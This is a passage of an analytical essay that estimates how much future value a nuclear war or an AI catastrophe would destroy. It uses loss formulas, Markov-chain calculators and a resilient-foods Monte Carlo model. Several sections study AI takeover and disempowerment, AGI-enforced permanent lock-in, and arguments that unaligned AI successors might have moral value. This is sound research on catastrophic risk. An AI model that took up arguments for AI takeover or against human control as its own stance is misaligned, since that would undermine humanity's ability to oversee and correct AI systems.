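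Arepo's calculation takes for granted that the survivors regain modern technology. The formula from the previous section, with its chances of collapse (*c*), extinction (*e*) and regaining industry (*r*), can include both steps. Let *s* be the successor's chance of success divided by ours. If a war without a collapse does no lasting harm, then:

***L* of a nuclear war = *c* × [1 − (1 − *e*) × *r* × *s*]**

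With the earlier example values of 50%, 5% and 90%, *L* is about 0.07 if a rebuilt civilisation has the same prospects as ours. With Arepo's lowest yearly risk, *L* rises to 0.11 at a friction of 1, 0.22 at 4 and 0.43 at 16. The rebuilt civilisation's prospects can therefore matter more than the chance of regaining industry.

### Many collapses

A successor that collapsed might have a successor of its own, which the calculation above ignores. Arepo built two calculators that allow for any number of collapses. They use a Markov chain, a model in which a civilisation moves between a few states with fixed probabilities. The states in the simpler calculator include a society before industry, an industrial society, a time of perils and a civilisation on several planets. The chain ends in extinction, which counts as 0, or in spreading to other stars, which counts as 1. The chance of success from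 any other state is the average of the chances from the states that could come next, weighted by how likely each one is:

**Chance from a state = Σ (probability of moving to each next state × chance from that state)**

Arepo's early inputs to the simpler calculator gave these results:

| Starting point | Chance of reaching the stars | Loss compared with extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 52% | – |
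| Society before industry | 23% | 0.56 |
| Industrial society before the time of perils | 27% | 0.48 |
| A later time of perils | 28% | 0.47 |

With these inputs, a collapse to a pre-industrial society is a little more than half as bad as extinction. Most of that loss remains even after the survivors regain modern technology. Regaining it raises their chance of success only from 23% to 28%, compared with 52% without the collapse.

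These are one person's guesses, and Arepo asks readers not to take them too seriously. The more detailed calculator takes about 65 inputs and treats the first rebuilt civilisation separately from later ones. David Denkenberger, co-founder of the food-resilience organisation ALLFED, supplied an alternative set of inputs.

| Inputs to the detailed calculator | Loss from a collapse to a society before industry | Loss from a collapse to an industrial society |
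|---|---|---|
| Arepo, pessimistic | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| Denkenberger | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Arepo, optimistic | 0.17 | 0.02 |

Arepo considers the pessimistic inputs closer to the truth. The estimates for a collapse to an industrial society differ by a factor of more than 17, so the calculators do not narrow the range of plausible answers much, but they do show which assumptions produce a high *L*. A collapse matters nearly as much as extinction only if one thinks that recovery is unlikely or that a second time of perils would be much more dangerous than the rest of ours.

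### Facing AI again

Neither calculator models AI separately from other dangers, which Arepo lists as a limitation. Nuclear weapons could threaten a civilisation for as long as it has them, but the danger from AI may be concentrated in the period when people first build systems more capable than themselves. If such systems arrived within about a decade and then either killed everyone or solved all our other problems, there would be little time for a nuclear war to happen first, and Arepo accepts that friction would hardly matter in that case.

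If a war happened first and ended AI development, the survivors' descendants would probably develop AI eventually, so the war would only have postponed the danger. If the chance of an AI catastrophe were 10% for both civilisations, that risk would lower their prospects equally and leave *L* unchanged. With a yearly risk of 0.1% from everything else and a friction of 1, *L* would still be 0.08. If our chance stayed at 10%, *L* would be 0.18 if theirs were 20%, and 0.03 if it were 5%.

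A rebuilt civilisation might handle AI better or worse than ours. Scarce energy and a small chip industry might slow AI development and give people more time to make it safe, and people might also be able to learn from our research. But institutions could be weaker, or rival states could be in a greater hurry. Arepo asks whether safe AI in one civilisation would be strong evidence that the next would also develop it safely. It would be strong evidence if the outcome depends mostly on technical facts that are the same for every civilisation, but much weaker evidence if it depends on politics and luck.

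The timing of the war matters too. If a war destroyed civilisation after we had developed advanced AI safely, the survivors might lose those systems and have to face the danger of developing them again. A 10% chance of an AI catastrophe would then reduce only the successor's prospects, and *L* in the same example would rise from 0.08 to 0.17.

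## Could a nuclear war worsen the long-run future without a collapse?

The formula for *L* in the last section counted lasting harm only from wars that cause a global collapse. A war could instead leave much of the world's industry and government working, but change which countries are powerful, how far they trust each other and whose values shape advanced AI. If *w* is the share of future value lost when a war causes no collapse, the formula becomes:

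***L* of a nuclear war = *c* × [1 − (1 − *e*) × *r* × *s*] + (1 − *c*) × *w***

The new term matters most if collapse is unlikely. Suppose one war in ten causes a collapse, and the other values are 5% for *e*, 90% for *r* and 1 for *s*. The first term is then about 0.015. A *w* of 0.02 would add 0.018, which would more than double the total.

### Progress that might not resume

*The Long-Term Significance of Reducing Global Catastrophic Risks* (Beckstead 2015), written for the funder now called Coefficient Giving, gives an early argument for taking *w* seriously. Some people who care about the far future wanted to work almost entirely on preventing extinction, because they expected humanity to recover from anything less. Beckstead replied that for nearly every danger, except possibly AI, events killing hundreds of millions of people are much more likely than extinction. If a small fraction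 of those events did permanent damage, they could matter about as much to the long run as extinction does.

The tournament superforecasters judged a nuclear catastrophe 54 times as likely as extinction from nuclear war, and an AI catastrophe 5.6 times as likely as extinction from AI. On these forecasts, nuclear catastrophes short of extinction would do as much expected long-run harm as nuclear extinction if each destroyed about 2% of the future's value. For AI, each would have to destroy about 22%.

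Beckstead expects permanent damage because the progress of the last few centuries has no precedent and nobody fully understands it. That progress includes democracy, religious tolerance, the abolition of slavery, greater equality for women and modern science. The economic historian Joel Mokyr told Beckstead that modern technology depended on an unusual scientific culture in Europe, without which no country would have developed computers or antibiotics. Historians probably agree even less about the causes of social progress.

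Beckstead compares humanity to a sapling whose owner knows almost nothing about trees. If the sapling lost 40% of its branches, the owner could not be confident that it would still grow into a great redwood. Past disasters offer little reassurance, because the world wars and the 1918 flu each killed at most about 5% of the world's population, and the Black Death came before rapid progress began.

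War could also damage science in particular. Researchers learn much of their craft directly from other researchers, in relatively few places. If a war hit those places hardest, discovery might stall for decades while existing weapons remained usable.

One reader of the essay, Colin Rust, pointed to the First World War, which killed many scientists and arguably helped to cause both the 1918 flu and the Second World War. But science advanced quickly in the decades after the war, so the example supports both sides. Beckstead's argument gives a good reason not to set *w* at zero, but we can't use it to work out how large *w* is, because not knowing what causes progress also makes the damage hard to estimate.

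### Who would build advanced AI?

Carl Shulman, Thornley's co-author, argues more specifically that most of the existential risk from nuclear weapons is indirect. Shulman (2020), in *Comment on "Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction"*, agreed that today's arsenals are very unlikely to kill everyone directly. He made the argument about indirect risk in a later exchange with Vasco Grilo, who had put the chance of extinction from nuclear war at about 6 in a trillion per year. Shulman considered Ord's much higher figure for nuclear war too high as an estimate of extinction, but he also thought it missed the main problem, the indirect risk.

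Shulman says a war could break up international cooperation and destroy liberal institutions that arose partly by luck and might not arise again. He says it could also lead governments to release biological weapons when defences against disease were failing. Grilo asked for evidence that a war would make such a release much more likely. Little evidence can exist, since no such war has happened. However, the Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of people in a secret biological weapons programme, and Shulman notes that it pursued pandemic weapons for use in this kind of war.

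Shulman's main example is a war with Russia that destroys most of the economies of NATO countries, along with their supply of computer chips, shortly before anyone builds AI more capable than people. China might then dominate both the world and the development of AI, and one dictator's values could become permanent. This could happen even without a severe nuclear winter.

The chip industry makes the example more plausible. MacAskill points out in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) that essential parts of the supply chain are in Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan, and that chip factories and the machines inside them take a long time to build. Those countries could therefore bargain with whichever country led in AI. A war that destroyed a few industrial sites could remove that check on the leading country and give a large advantage to any country that still had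 plenty of working chips.

It is less clear that China would be left in the lead. Grilo replied that the United States might attack China too, to avoid leaving it as the dominant power. AI could also cause the war. OscarD (2026), in *Would democracy and good values recover after civilisational collapse?*, imagines that a country losing the race to build superhuman AI becomes afraid and starts a war that turns nuclear. In that case, the leaders in AI might be among the first targets.

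### Would people's values get worse?

MacAskill expects people's values to be worse after a catastrophe that kills billions. The catastrophe might destroy existing democracies, and he thinks the world has more of them today than it probably would if history were rerun. He also expects people to become less cooperative, less trusting and less open-minded about morality.

OscarD thinks these claims are too confident. China and Russia would suffer terribly, as would the United States and Europe, and the places likely to suffer least, such as Australia and New Zealand, are unusually democratic. Democracy also seems to have begun independently about four times: in ancient Greece, in ancient India, among the Iroquois and in Tlaxcala (now part of Mexico). This count comes from a list of 74 civilisations that OscarD had an AI model compile and then checked only quickly. Ruthless people might do well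 at first by looting, but communities that cooperate could do better after a few years.

These points are reasonable for a slow recovery from collapse, which was OscarD's subject, but they are less reassuring if advanced AI arrives soon after a war that leaves industry standing. Australia and New Zealand do not make advanced chips, so even if they survive as democracies, they might have little influence on who builds AI. David Denkenberger made a similar reply to OscarD. Even if good values would eventually return, worse ones could shape AI first and become permanent.

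A war could also change values for the better. Beckstead considered whether a catastrophe might serve as a warning, but thought people would learn too narrow a lesson. The 1918 flu, for example, made people worry about pandemics but did nothing to prepare them for nuclear weapons. Another reader, Sören Mindermann, objected that the flu did not result from a failure of cooperation between countries, and that a disaster that did might teach governments to cooperate on other problems. Beckstead answered that earlier wars had not helped countries cooperate on climate change. However, the founding of the United Nations after the enormous losses of the Second World War suggests that governments do learn something general from war.

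Others told Beckstead that interrupting modern civilisation might be good in itself, because that civilisation harms animals, the environment and traditional cultures. Beckstead thinks modern progress has been good overall, and that people could correct many of its faults with far less harm than a global catastrophe would cause.

*Nuclear weapons*, by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, also describes both possible harms and possible benefits. The harms include an end to the taboo on using nuclear weapons, and rule under emergency plans that tend to be less democratic than normal government. The benefits are the ones mentioned earlier, disarmament and greater caution.

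### Would a delay in AI development help?

A large nuclear war would probably slow AI development by destroying chip factories, data centres and power stations, and cutting off trade. It might also lead surviving governments to put more of their remaining resources into military AI. People disagree about whether a delay would be good for the long run.

The lost time would matter very little. In the earlier example of a million-year future, a 20-year delay would lose 0.0024% of the total value. If the chance of an AI catastrophe that destroys everything were 10%, lowering it to 9.99% or raising it to 10.01% would matter more than four times as much as the delay. It is therefore much more important whether people would handle AI better or worse when it arrived later.

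The argument for delaying AI is that institutions are not ready for it. MacAskill wants to slow the period of fastest AI progress so that people have time to understand it and respond. Mindermann went further, suggesting that people who expect institutions to be unprepared might see a major catastrophe as the only path to a good outcome, because it could give society a few hundred more years to improve.

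Beckstead doubted that a catastrophe would slow technology more than social progress. He also thought people could do little to prepare for a technology decades before it arrived, so the character of the people and institutions in charge when it arrived would matter more. On this view, AI would be more dangerous if less careful scientists built it later, under an authoritarian government in a violent world.

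The point about preparation was stronger in 2015 than it is today, because safety researchers can now study powerful AI systems directly and could use more time well. But war is a bad way to gain that time, because the methods of slowing down that Forethought describes mostly depend on agreements between rival countries, or on a leading country far enough ahead to pause safely. War would make agreements harder to reach. It might give one surviving country a long lead, but that country could use it to take control of the world instead of pausing.

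### How likely are these effects?

Grilo accepts that indirect effects could be important, but doubts they are likely. He told Shulman that he would not be surprised if the chance of a nuclear war leading to an AI lock-in this century were below 1 in 100 million. He pointed out that researchers had hardly studied how much it would matter if an autocracy developed powerful AI first. A paper on lock-in Shulman had co-written was mostly about whether lock-in was feasible, not how likely it was. Shulman agreed that journals had published little about AI under dictatorships, but did not think lock-in was a remote possibility if the Chinese Communist Party led AI development.

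Grilo is right about the lack of research, but his figure of 1 in 100 million seems far too low. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a permanent AI dictatorship without a war, and a full-scale nuclear war would raise it by only a hundredth, to 1.01%. With Ord's 5% chance of such a war over a century, the war would add 5 in a million to the chance of lock-in, which is 500 times Grilo's figure. To get a figure as low as his, one has to think that lock-in is almost impossible, that a war would almost certainly leave its probability unchanged, or that the ways a war could raise and lower it cancel out almost exactly.

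Grilo also cites an estimate that no country could destroy more than about 65,000 square kilometres in a nuclear first strike, an area smaller than Portugal and equal to about 3.4% of the world's urban area. This is a good reason to doubt that the explosions alone would end civilisation everywhere. But that area could include most NATO capitals and many of the most important factories.

The change in 80,000 Hours' estimates shows how little evidence there is. Its older profile, *Nuclear war*, put the direct existential risk over the next century below 0.01% and the indirect risk about ten times higher. In its newer profile, 80,000 Hours guesses that indirect effects are no more likely than direct ones to cause an existential catastrophe, and puts the total risk at around 0.01%. Its estimate of the indirect risk has therefore fallen from as much as 0.1% to about 0.005% or less. Both profiles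 count only existential catastrophes, so they leave out smaller but lasting losses.

### Adding up the routes

All these effects can go into one sum, of the same kind as the earlier formula for adding benefits:

***w* = Σ (change in the probability of an outcome because of the war × share of future value lost)**

The change is negative if the war makes a bad outcome less likely. The numbers below are invented and only illustrate the method.

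| Route to a lasting loss | Change in probability (percentage points) | Share lost | Contribution to *w* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent dictatorship with the help of AI | +2 | 0.5 | 0.010 |
| AI takeover, because countries cooperate less | +2 | 0.9 | 0.018 |
| AI takeover, with more time for safety research | −1 | 0.9 | −0.009 |
| Extinction from biological weapons | +0.1 | 1 | 0.001 |
| Slightly worse institutions that last | +5 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
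| Total | | | 0.0225 |

In this example, the war destroys a little over 2% of the future's expected value without causing a collapse. If war had no effect on the chance of a dictatorship, as Grilo suspects, *w* would still be 0.0125. But if the extra time for safety research lowered the chance of an AI takeover by 4 percentage points instead of 1, *w* would be about −0.005, so the war would slightly increase the future's expected value.

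A smaller nuclear war, such as one between India and Pakistan, would have almost no chance of causing extinction directly. But it could encourage other countries to build nuclear or biological weapons and make agreements on AI harder to reach. These indirect effects might account for nearly all of the war's long-run harm.

### Preventing the war or preventing its effects

Grilo argues that even if most of the long-run harm is indirect, preventing nuclear war is probably not the best way to avoid it. Funders connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, had influenced about $15.3 million of grants on nuclear risk. Most of it seemed to be for limiting a war's immediate damage, especially famine. It would be a suspicious coincidence if the same work were also the best way to prevent a permanent dictatorship. Grilo would rather fund research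 on totalitarianism, and suspects that some efforts to make China more democratic would do more good than trying to stop it from becoming the only great power after a war.

He also thinks that most of the risk of permanent dictatorship does not involve a major catastrophe. He cites forecasters on the website Metaculus, who thought an AI dystopia by 2050 was about five times as likely as an AI catastrophe that wipes out humanity. This is weak evidence because the comparison does not show whether a war would come before the dystopia.

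The coincidence argument is stronger against famine relief than against preventing war. Preventing a war also removes the risk that it would weaken cooperation, release biological weapons or change who builds AI. But preparing for famine might still have some long-run benefit, because governments that knew they could feed their people would have less reason to ban food exports or fight over supplies.

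Shulman agrees with much of Grilo's conclusion. He would judge food aid for neutral countries mainly by the lives it saves, and in the past he wanted to spend less than 1% as much on nuclear work unrelated to AI as on AI. He disagrees about unusually effective ways of making nuclear war less likely, which he thinks are very scarce. He expects that any measure good enough to compete with the best work for future generations would also save enough people alive today to justify most of the spending.

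## How much future value would an AI catastrophe destroy?

A nuclear war would harm the long-run future mainly by setting humanity back, while an AI catastrophe would harm it by changing who or what is in control. The share of future value lost, *L*, therefore depends on what the new rulers, whether people or AI systems, do with the future and on how good it would have been without them.

### How good would the future have been?

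Avoiding catastrophe does not guarantee a very good future. In *Better Futures*, a series of essays written partly with Fin Moorhouse, MacAskill (2025) separates two quantities. "Surviving" is the chance of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century. "Flourishing" is the average value of the future if humanity avoids that loss, as a share of the value of the best feasible future. MacAskill puts Surviving above 80% and Flourishing below 10%.

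If the chance of survival is 80% and the average surviving future is worth 10% of the best one, the expected value of the future is 8% of the best. Removing all risk to survival would raise this to 10%, a gain of 2 percentage points. Making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much.

The figure for Flourishing is low because the essays set a very high standard. They describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy, free people living in peace, which could still miss most of the possible value, for example by mistreating conscious software or never settling other stars. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* treats the value of the future as a product of many factors, so a low score on any one of them makes the total low. If there were ten factors and humanity scored 80% on each, the future would be worth only 11% of the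 best possible one. A comment in *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* points out that such a future could still be wonderful by today's standards.

*L* measures a loss relative to the expected future, not the best one. If humans in control would achieve 10% of the best future's value and an AI civilisation would achieve 5%, *L* would be 0.5. Someone who compared both futures with the best one might call them both nearly worthless and overlook that one is worth twice as much as the other.

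Each kind of AI catastrophe could have a wide range of values for *L*:

| Outcome | *L* is near 1 if | *L* is well below 1 if | *L* is above 1 if |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems kill everyone | The systems have no experiences and create nothing of value | They build a civilisation of good lives | They create more suffering than happiness |
| Humans survive without control | Most value depends on resources that the AI systems waste | The systems use those resources well, or a comfortable human population is most of what matters | The systems create great suffering, among humans or other beings |
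| A small group rules permanently | The rulers spend almost everything on things of no value | They care about others, or bargain with people who do | They are cruel on a large scale |
| Poor values become permanent | One flaw spoils nearly everything | The flaw affects only part of life | The flaw causes mass suffering, for example among digital workers |

### Could AI successors have moral value?

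Some researchers expect that if AI systems replaced humanity, the systems' existence would have no moral value. In *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, a written debate Toby Tremlett hosted in 2025, David Manheim argued that nobody knows how to create sentience and that developers have very little control over AI systems. If so, the most likely result of a takeover would be machines without feelings that pursue a pointless goal forever. Another participant, Greg Colbourn, compared such machines to viruses, which may be alive but do not matter morally.

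The AI researcher Paul Christiano thinks people are too quick to imagine AI systems as humanity's children. He finds it just as realistic to compare them to companies, and pictures an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe and maximising its own version of profit.

Matthew Barnett, who quotes this passage, makes the opposite case in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*. Barnett argues that consciousness is probably not rare, since many people think octopuses have it, and their last common ancestor with humans was a very primitive worm. Several leading theories explain consciousness by how a mind processes information, and a machine could process information that way too. Barnett also argues that a strange goal would not make a machine's life worthless, since an AI system might enjoy making paperclips as much as a person enjoys owning a luxury watch.

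Barnett also doubts that humans would do much better. AI systems learn largely from human writing, so their values may resemble ours. Few people want to fill the universe with happy beings, and Barnett expects most of them to spend their new wealth on themselves. Whether the machines that serve them are conscious would depend mostly on which kind is cheaper to make, and that would be the same under human or AI rule. Barnett concludes that, on the total view, it is unclear whether making AI share human preferences is good or bad.

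The argument about consciousness is strong, but the argument about human priorities has a weakness. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) explains how a small minority could have a large effect through trade. Most people might be satisfied with a comfortable life in the Milky Way and let total utilitarians have every other galaxy. Both groups would then get nearly everything they want. So it may not matter much that few humans are utilitarians, as long as some utilitarians keep enough power to bargain. An AI takeover would remove that power, and AI systems might not include a similar minority.

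Christiano gives another reason to keep humans in control, which a commenter quotes in *Are we confident that superintelligent artificial intelligence disempowering humans would be bad?* He argues that even if people knew how to build an AI that would probably be a good successor without sharing their goals, it would be better to build one that shares them. Humanity could then decide later whether to hand over control, whereas it probably could not undo a takeover.

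These arguments suggest that *L* is somewhat below 1 for extinction caused by AI, but they don't determine how far below. If there is a 50% chance that the successors have experiences, and their civilisation would then be half as valuable as ours, *L* is 0.75. Someone who cares only about the human species would still set *L* at 1. Barnett rejects that view because it discriminates by species.

If humans died out and left no AI successors, another species or aliens might still replace us. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill guesses that if most other mammals survived, another species would more likely than not build a civilisation. If none did, he thinks there is about a 50% chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the universe. If both chances are 50%, the probability that nobody replaces us is 25%.

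This could make an AI takeover much worse than ordinary extinction, because the AI systems would probably occupy the space that a replacement civilisation would otherwise use. Suppose a human future is worth 100 and any replacement would be equally good. If ordinary extinction leaves an expected value of 75, it destroys 25. A takeover that leads to a worthless AI civilisation destroys all 100, four times as much, so *L* is 4. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen doubts that another species would develop a culture like ours. If only aliens could replace us, *L* falls to 2, and if nobody could, it returns to 1. The remaining examples assume that nobody would replace us.

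### Survival without control

On the total view, *L* depends little on how many people an AI takeover would kill, whether half of humanity, as Greenblatt guesses, or nobody. About 10²² star systems are within reach, and disempowered humans confined to Earth would live in only one of them. Almost all of the long-run value would depend on what the AI systems did with the rest.

Survival matters much more to someone who thinks that additional happy lives add less and less value. MacAskill finds it problematic to prefer a gamble with a 90% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of a utopia twenty times larger to a guaranteed ordinary utopia. If he is right, AI systems that left people the solar system and treated them well could preserve much of the future's value. *L* might then be well below 1, although people would still have lost the freedom to govern themselves.

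### Rule by a small group

A surprising number of people who read drafts of *Convergence and Compromise* thought that even a world dictator would probably create a very good future. One argument for this is that selfish wishes are easy to satisfy. Someone who owned a galaxy would have all the comfort money could buy, so they might use the rest to do good even if they only weakly wanted to.

Forethought replies that some selfish wishes have no limit, such as wanting to live longer or own more galaxies. Today's billionaires give away only a small share of what their wealth could earn. They hold about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away around $50 billion a year, or about 6% of that income.

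But even 6% could preserve a lot of value. If a dictator used 6% of all resources in the best possible way and wasted the rest, the future would be worth 6% of the best one. If humanity would otherwise have reached only 10% of the best future's value, *L* would be 0.4. The dictator would have to know what is good as well as want some of it, though, and a dictator can avoid hearing any argument that might change their mind.

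People who seize power are also more likely than others to be sadistic, narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic, and some might torture their enemies for entertainment. In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Tom Davidson leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one, largely for this reason. Developers train AI systems to be kind and honest, while evolution often rewarded humans for selfishness and cruelty.

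Davidson gives several reasons for doubt. A takeover would be evidence that training had failed, so the AI systems involved would probably have worse values than most. Future systems may also spend most of their training on automated tasks that reward success instead of kindness. And a completely secure human ruler would have less reason to mistreat people.

The subjects of a permanent regime might not be unhappy. MacAskill expects that rulers with advanced technology could design new people and digital minds to support them, and so would not need surveillance or terror. Such a regime could have a low *L* if happiness is all that matters, but an *L* close to 1 if people also need autonomy, truth or the chance to improve their values.

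Whether *L* exceeds 1 depends partly on how much suffering counts relative to happiness. Suppose the future would otherwise contain 100 units of happiness and no suffering, and a dictatorship would produce 85 units of happiness and 15 of suffering. If the two count equally, *L* is 0.3. MacAskill estimates in draft work that suffering should count about 4 to 10 times as much as happiness. *L* is 0.75 if suffering counts 4 times as much and 1.65 if it counts 10 times as much.

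A reader of *Beyond Existential Risk* doubted that the far future would contain many lives worse than death, because people could choose to end their lives. The reader made an exception for suffering that someone deliberately creates as a threat. Such threats could be a serious problem, since a group that cares about suffering is easy to blackmail with them. A cruel ruler could also prevent victims from ending their lives.

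### Milder lock-in

Poor values could become permanent even without a dictator. Future societies might treat conscious software as property. They might make the opposite mistake by giving votes to digital beings that multiply quickly and outvote everyone else, which would be a disaster if human values matter most. Or they might let whoever reaches other stars first keep them forever.

The size of the loss, *L*, depends on how the flaw affects the other things people value. If a bad law spoils 5% of what people value and has no effect on the rest, *L* is 0.05. If value is a product of factors and the law halves one of them, *L* is 0.5, even if nothing else gets worse.

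### Are futures all or nothing?

Estimating all these values would be unnecessary if every future were either nearly worthless or nearly perfect. Bostrom's "Maxipok" rule suits such a world. Under this rule, people who want to do the most good impartially should maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. *Beyond Existential Risk*, by MacAskill and Guive Assadi, argues against the rule. They call the assumption behind it "Dichotomy", which is that possible futures form two clusters, one with little or no value and one with very high value, and that nothing we do could lead to a future between them.

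MacAskill and Assadi divide the benefit of an action into two parts. Let *P*₀ be the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe if we do nothing special, and *K*₀ the average value of the future if we avoid it. The action changes these to *P*₁ and *K*₁. If a future after an existential catastrophe is worth 0, then:

**Benefit = (*P*₁ − *P*₀) × *K*₀ + *P*₁ × (*K*₁ − *K*₀)**

The first term is the existential impact, which comes from changing the chance of catastrophe. The second is the trajectory impact, which comes from making the future better or worse if there is no catastrophe.

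In the earlier example of an authoritarian world government that prevents bioterrorism, *P* rises from 0.99 to 1 and *K* falls from 1 to 0.95. The existential impact is 0.01 × 1 = 0.01, and the trajectory impact is 1 × (−0.05) = −0.05. The total is −0.04, but someone following Maxipok would still choose the world government because the rule includes only the existential impact. The example could not arise if Dichotomy were true, because a permanent loss of 5% would be impossible.

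MacAskill and Assadi consider three defences of Dichotomy:

- **Good societies converge.** Any civilisation that is good enough might keep improving until it is nearly perfect, as a planet's gravity pulls in anything that comes too close. They reply that people may learn what is good and not care, or avoid learning it.
- **Value has an upper limit.** If a common-sense utopia is already close to the limit, most surviving futures might be about equally good. But suffering does not seem to have a similar limit, since a hell ten times as large seems about ten times as bad. Futures could then range from good to extremely bad. Even a tiny chance of a hell that filled the universe would make humanity's survival bad in expectation, which is hardly a reason to follow Maxipok.
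- **The best things are vastly better than the rest.** If the best use of resources is thousands of times better than most others, any society that does something else achieves almost nothing. MacAskill and Assadi are undecided about this. In one survey, over half of people said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. However, the perceived strength of light and sound grows much more slowly than its physical strength, and pleasure may work the same way.

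They add that different groups might divide up the universe, and the future's value would then depend on how much the best groups controlled. A group that held 30% of the resources and used them perfectly could produce 30% of the possible value, even if everyone else produced nothing. A reader replied that if thousands of groups shared the universe, good and bad ones would average out, and the total would be about the same in every future where humanity survived that long. This argument holds only if the groups' values are largely independent, which they would not be if one country or company dominated early space settlement.

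The strongest objection is that Maxipok does not depend on such an extreme form of Dichotomy. Another reader suggested the weaker claim that most things that could become permanent and move us away from the best outcomes would leave the future less than 10% as good as it would have been. If so, most bad lock-ins would themselves be existential catastrophes, and trying to prevent existential catastrophes would usually be the right policy. Bostrom called Maxipok only a rule of thumb, so critics would have to show that another rule leads to better decisions, not just find a single counterexample. Rival powers may also find it easier to agree not to destroy the world than to agree on which values should shape it.

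This is a good defence of Maxipok as a practical guide, but it does not justify setting *L* at 1 for every AI catastrophe. Milder lock-ins could matter as much as the worst ones if they are more likely.

### Would the loss be permanent?

An AI dictatorship has a high *L* only if it lasts for much of the future. Suppose a regime destroys 80% of the value of every year it lasts, and the future returns to normal as soon as it falls. In a future of a million years with the same value each year, its *L* would be:

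| Chance of falling each year | Expected duration | *L* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 years | 0.0008 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 years | 0.08 |
| 1 in 1 million | 630,000 years | 0.51 |
| 1 in 10 million | 950,000 years | 0.76 |

No government in history has been nearly as stable as the last two rows require. Rulers die, their successors want different things, and rivals or new technologies overthrow them. *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, explains how artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human mental work, might remove these causes of change. As Forethought summarises the argument, a dominant government could take four steps:

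1. Train an AGI to understand a constitution and make enforcing it the AGI's goal.
2. Put the AGI in charge of police and military forces made up of AI systems and robots that obey the constitution.
3. Store copies of the AGI in many places, so that no accident or attack can destroy them all.
4. Reload the original from time to time to check that later versions still have the same goals.

The last step has no human equivalent. It would be like Americans bringing back James Madison whenever they disagreed about what the US Constitution meant.

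MacAskill describes several other ways to make a regime last. Rulers might live indefinitely or copy themselves. If Stalin had been able to copy himself, every member of the government, police and army could have been a copy of him. People might alter their own minds so that no evidence could change their religious or political beliefs. Technology might advance until nothing was left to invent, and a world government would have no foreign rivals. If many groups settled space instead, each might keep its territory for ever, because the distances between stars could make attack much harder than defence.

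A regime would not need all this technology at the start. Rulers who were secure for 10 years could use that time to become secure for another 20, then 40, and so on. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If each period is twice as long as the last, 17 periods add up to more than a million years. Rulers with a 95% chance of surviving each period would have about a 42% chance of surviving all 17, but with an 80% chance per period, they would have only about a 2% chance. The argument therefore depends on rulers being very likely to survive each period from the beginning, or becoming more so as their technology improves.

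Critics doubt that values will ever settle in this way. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) calls it contentious to claim that a society's values are easy to shape early on and rigid later, a pattern that MacAskill compares to cooling glass. One reader of *Beyond Existential Risk* pointed out that an AGI would keep learning, and that new discoveries could change what the concepts in its goals mean. Reloading the original AGI would reveal the change, but the original might not understand the new situation well enough to judge it. The same reader suggested that AI systems might sometimes have good strategic reasons to act at random, which could eventually let a society escape its settled values.

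These objections make it doubtful that any constitution would keep exactly the same meaning for a million years. They are less convincing as reasons to think a regime would lose power, because it could reinterpret its founding ideas many times and still keep everyone else out of power.

Scepticism about permanence also poses a problem for people who worry about AI takeover but not about lock-in. If everything except extinction eventually stops mattering, whether a civilisation is human or AI might stop mattering too. Anyone who treats an AI takeover as a lasting loss has to believe that who takes control this century can permanently affect how good the future is. It is then hard to dismiss the possibility that a human dictatorship could do the same.

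Researchers disagree about how likely lock-in is. In the debate that Tremlett hosted, MacAskill said it was quite a bit more likely this century than extinction, while Mogensen's first reaction was that extinction was at least as likely. They may disagree partly about definitions, since MacAskill was thinking especially of the extinction of all intelligent life from Earth, which would not have happened if AI systems had replaced humanity. Colbourn, who doubts that such systems would matter morally, put the chance that AI wipes out all life on Earth this century at about 90% unless governments enforce a worldwide ban on developing superhuman AI.

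## What have models that compare the two directly found?

A model that compares nuclear war and AI directly needs a probability and a value of *L* for each. Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2022) estimated these numbers in *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* to answer a narrower question. They asked whether a donor who cares about the long-run future should give the next dollar to AI safety research or to resilient foods. Resilient foods, such as mushrooms, seaweed and protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas, need much less sunlight than ordinary crops. In a nuclear winter, they might prevent most of the famine and make civilisational collapse less likely.

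The study measures losses as percentages of humanity's "far future potential", which is close to *L*. In the study, an AI catastrophe means extinction or a similarly permanent loss, so its *L* is about 1. The *L* of a nuclear war is one of the model's inputs.

### The nuclear inputs

Denkenberger and colleagues built two Monte Carlo models with the same structure. In a Monte Carlo model, a computer picks a random value for each uncertain input, calculates the result and repeats this thousands of times. Denkenberger chose the inputs for one model, partly from a survey of researchers who study global catastrophes. Anders Sandberg, a co-author then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, chose the inputs for the other.

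In outline, the benefit of preparing resilient foods is:

**Benefit = yearly chance of war × years the preparation stays useful × *L* of the war × share of the loss prevented**

Dividing by the cost gives the benefit per dollar. The models also include smaller shocks that cut world food production by about 10%, such as a regional nuclear war or a large volcanic eruption. The table gives the 5th to 95th percentile of each input, with the mean in brackets.

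| Input | Survey-based model | Sandberg's model |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of a full-scale US–Russia nuclear war | 0.006% to 2% (0.6%) | 0.02% to 1.5% (0.5%) |
| Future potential lost in such a war | 1% to 90% (42%) | 5% to 10% (7%) |
| Share of that loss prevented | 3% to 90% (30%) | 10% to 50% (20%) |
| Yearly chance of a 10% food shock | 1% to 8% (3%) | 0.5% to 1.5% (0.9%) |
| Future potential lost in a 10% food shock | 0.03% to 40% (13%) | 0.001% to 0.1% (0.03%) |
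| Years the preparation stays useful | 5 to 50 (20) | 30 to 150 (75) |
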